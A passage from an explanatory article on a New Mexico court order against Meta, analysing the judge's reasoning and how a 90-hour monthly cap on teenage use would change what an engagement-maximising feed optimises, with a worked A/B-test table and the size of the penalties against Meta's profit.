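Biedscheid also thought that restricting autoplay and recommendations only at Meta, the one company in his court, could damage it unreasonably while its competitors carried on as before. He left rules for the whole industry to legislators and regulators. Europe has such rules in the Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission opened proceedings that cover addictive design against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024.

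Meta had suggested comparing its platforms to a polluting factory, where a court may stop the emissions but not shut the plant. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, with the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the harm to children as the pollution. Changing the algorithms, he wrote, would be like putting the factory into receivership, where an outsider takes over its management. The comparison fails for the recommender because a factory can install a filter and still make the same goods, whereas the time a teenager is harmed by using a feed is also part of the engagement that the feed is built to maximise.

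### What a 90-hour cap changes

The cap of 90 hours a month allows about three hours a day. Meta's data showed that the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers by time spent on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day, or 145 hours in a 30-day month. The cap would cut their use by at least 38%.

A cap limits how high the metric can go for one person without changing what the system maximises. Without a cap, the system tries to raise a user's hours. With one, it in effect tries to raise this:

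Counted hours = the smaller of (hours the user would spend, 90)

Suppose a platform has three teenage users who would spend 30, 60 and 145 hours a month on it. Engineers test a new ranking that makes the platform harder to put down, so each of them wants to spend 20% longer on it.

| User | Old ranking, no cap | New ranking, no cap | Old ranking, cap | New ranking, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 | 36 | 30 | 36 |
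| Moderate | 60 | 72 | 60 | 72 |
| Heavy | 145 | 174 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 235 | 282 | 180 | 198 |

The new ranking still wins the A/B test. The cap reduces its advantage from 20% to 10% because the platform gains nothing from holding the heavy user past the cap. The other two users are as profitable to hold as before. Even for the heavy user, the system still chooses whatever it predicts will get the most engagement until the time runs out.

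The order also sets no daily limit. A teenager could use up the month's 90 hours in ten days by watching for nine hours a day. Much of that could be at night, when the order only requires notifications to stop. The cap also treats good and bad hours the same. If the invented clip B left a viewer incapacitated for an hour three times a day, they would not reach the cap until the end of the month.

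But unlike a better ranking formula, the cap limits the worst cases without requiring anyone to measure how a user is faring. Like the limits on flashing images, it is separate from the metric, so the system can't raise its score by exploiting a flawed measure of well-being.

Users may find ways around the cap, which applies only to accounts that Meta knows or estimates to belong to minors. Biedscheid described the age checks he could order as "far from ideal or sufficient". A teenager who runs out of time can also open TikTok or YouTube. According to PBS News, the order sets no deadline for the measures, and it is unclear how easily Meta can introduce them or how well they would protect anyone.

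The payments give Meta even less reason to change its ranking. The company made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The $942 million in New Mexico is less than six days of that profit, and the $17 billion settlement is about three and a half months of it. Payments as large as the settlement may well make managers more careful, since other plaintiffs could follow. But the $567 million, most of which will pay for treatment, doesn't grow when a teenager stays for another hour, so below the cap that hour is worth as much to Meta as it was before the ruling.
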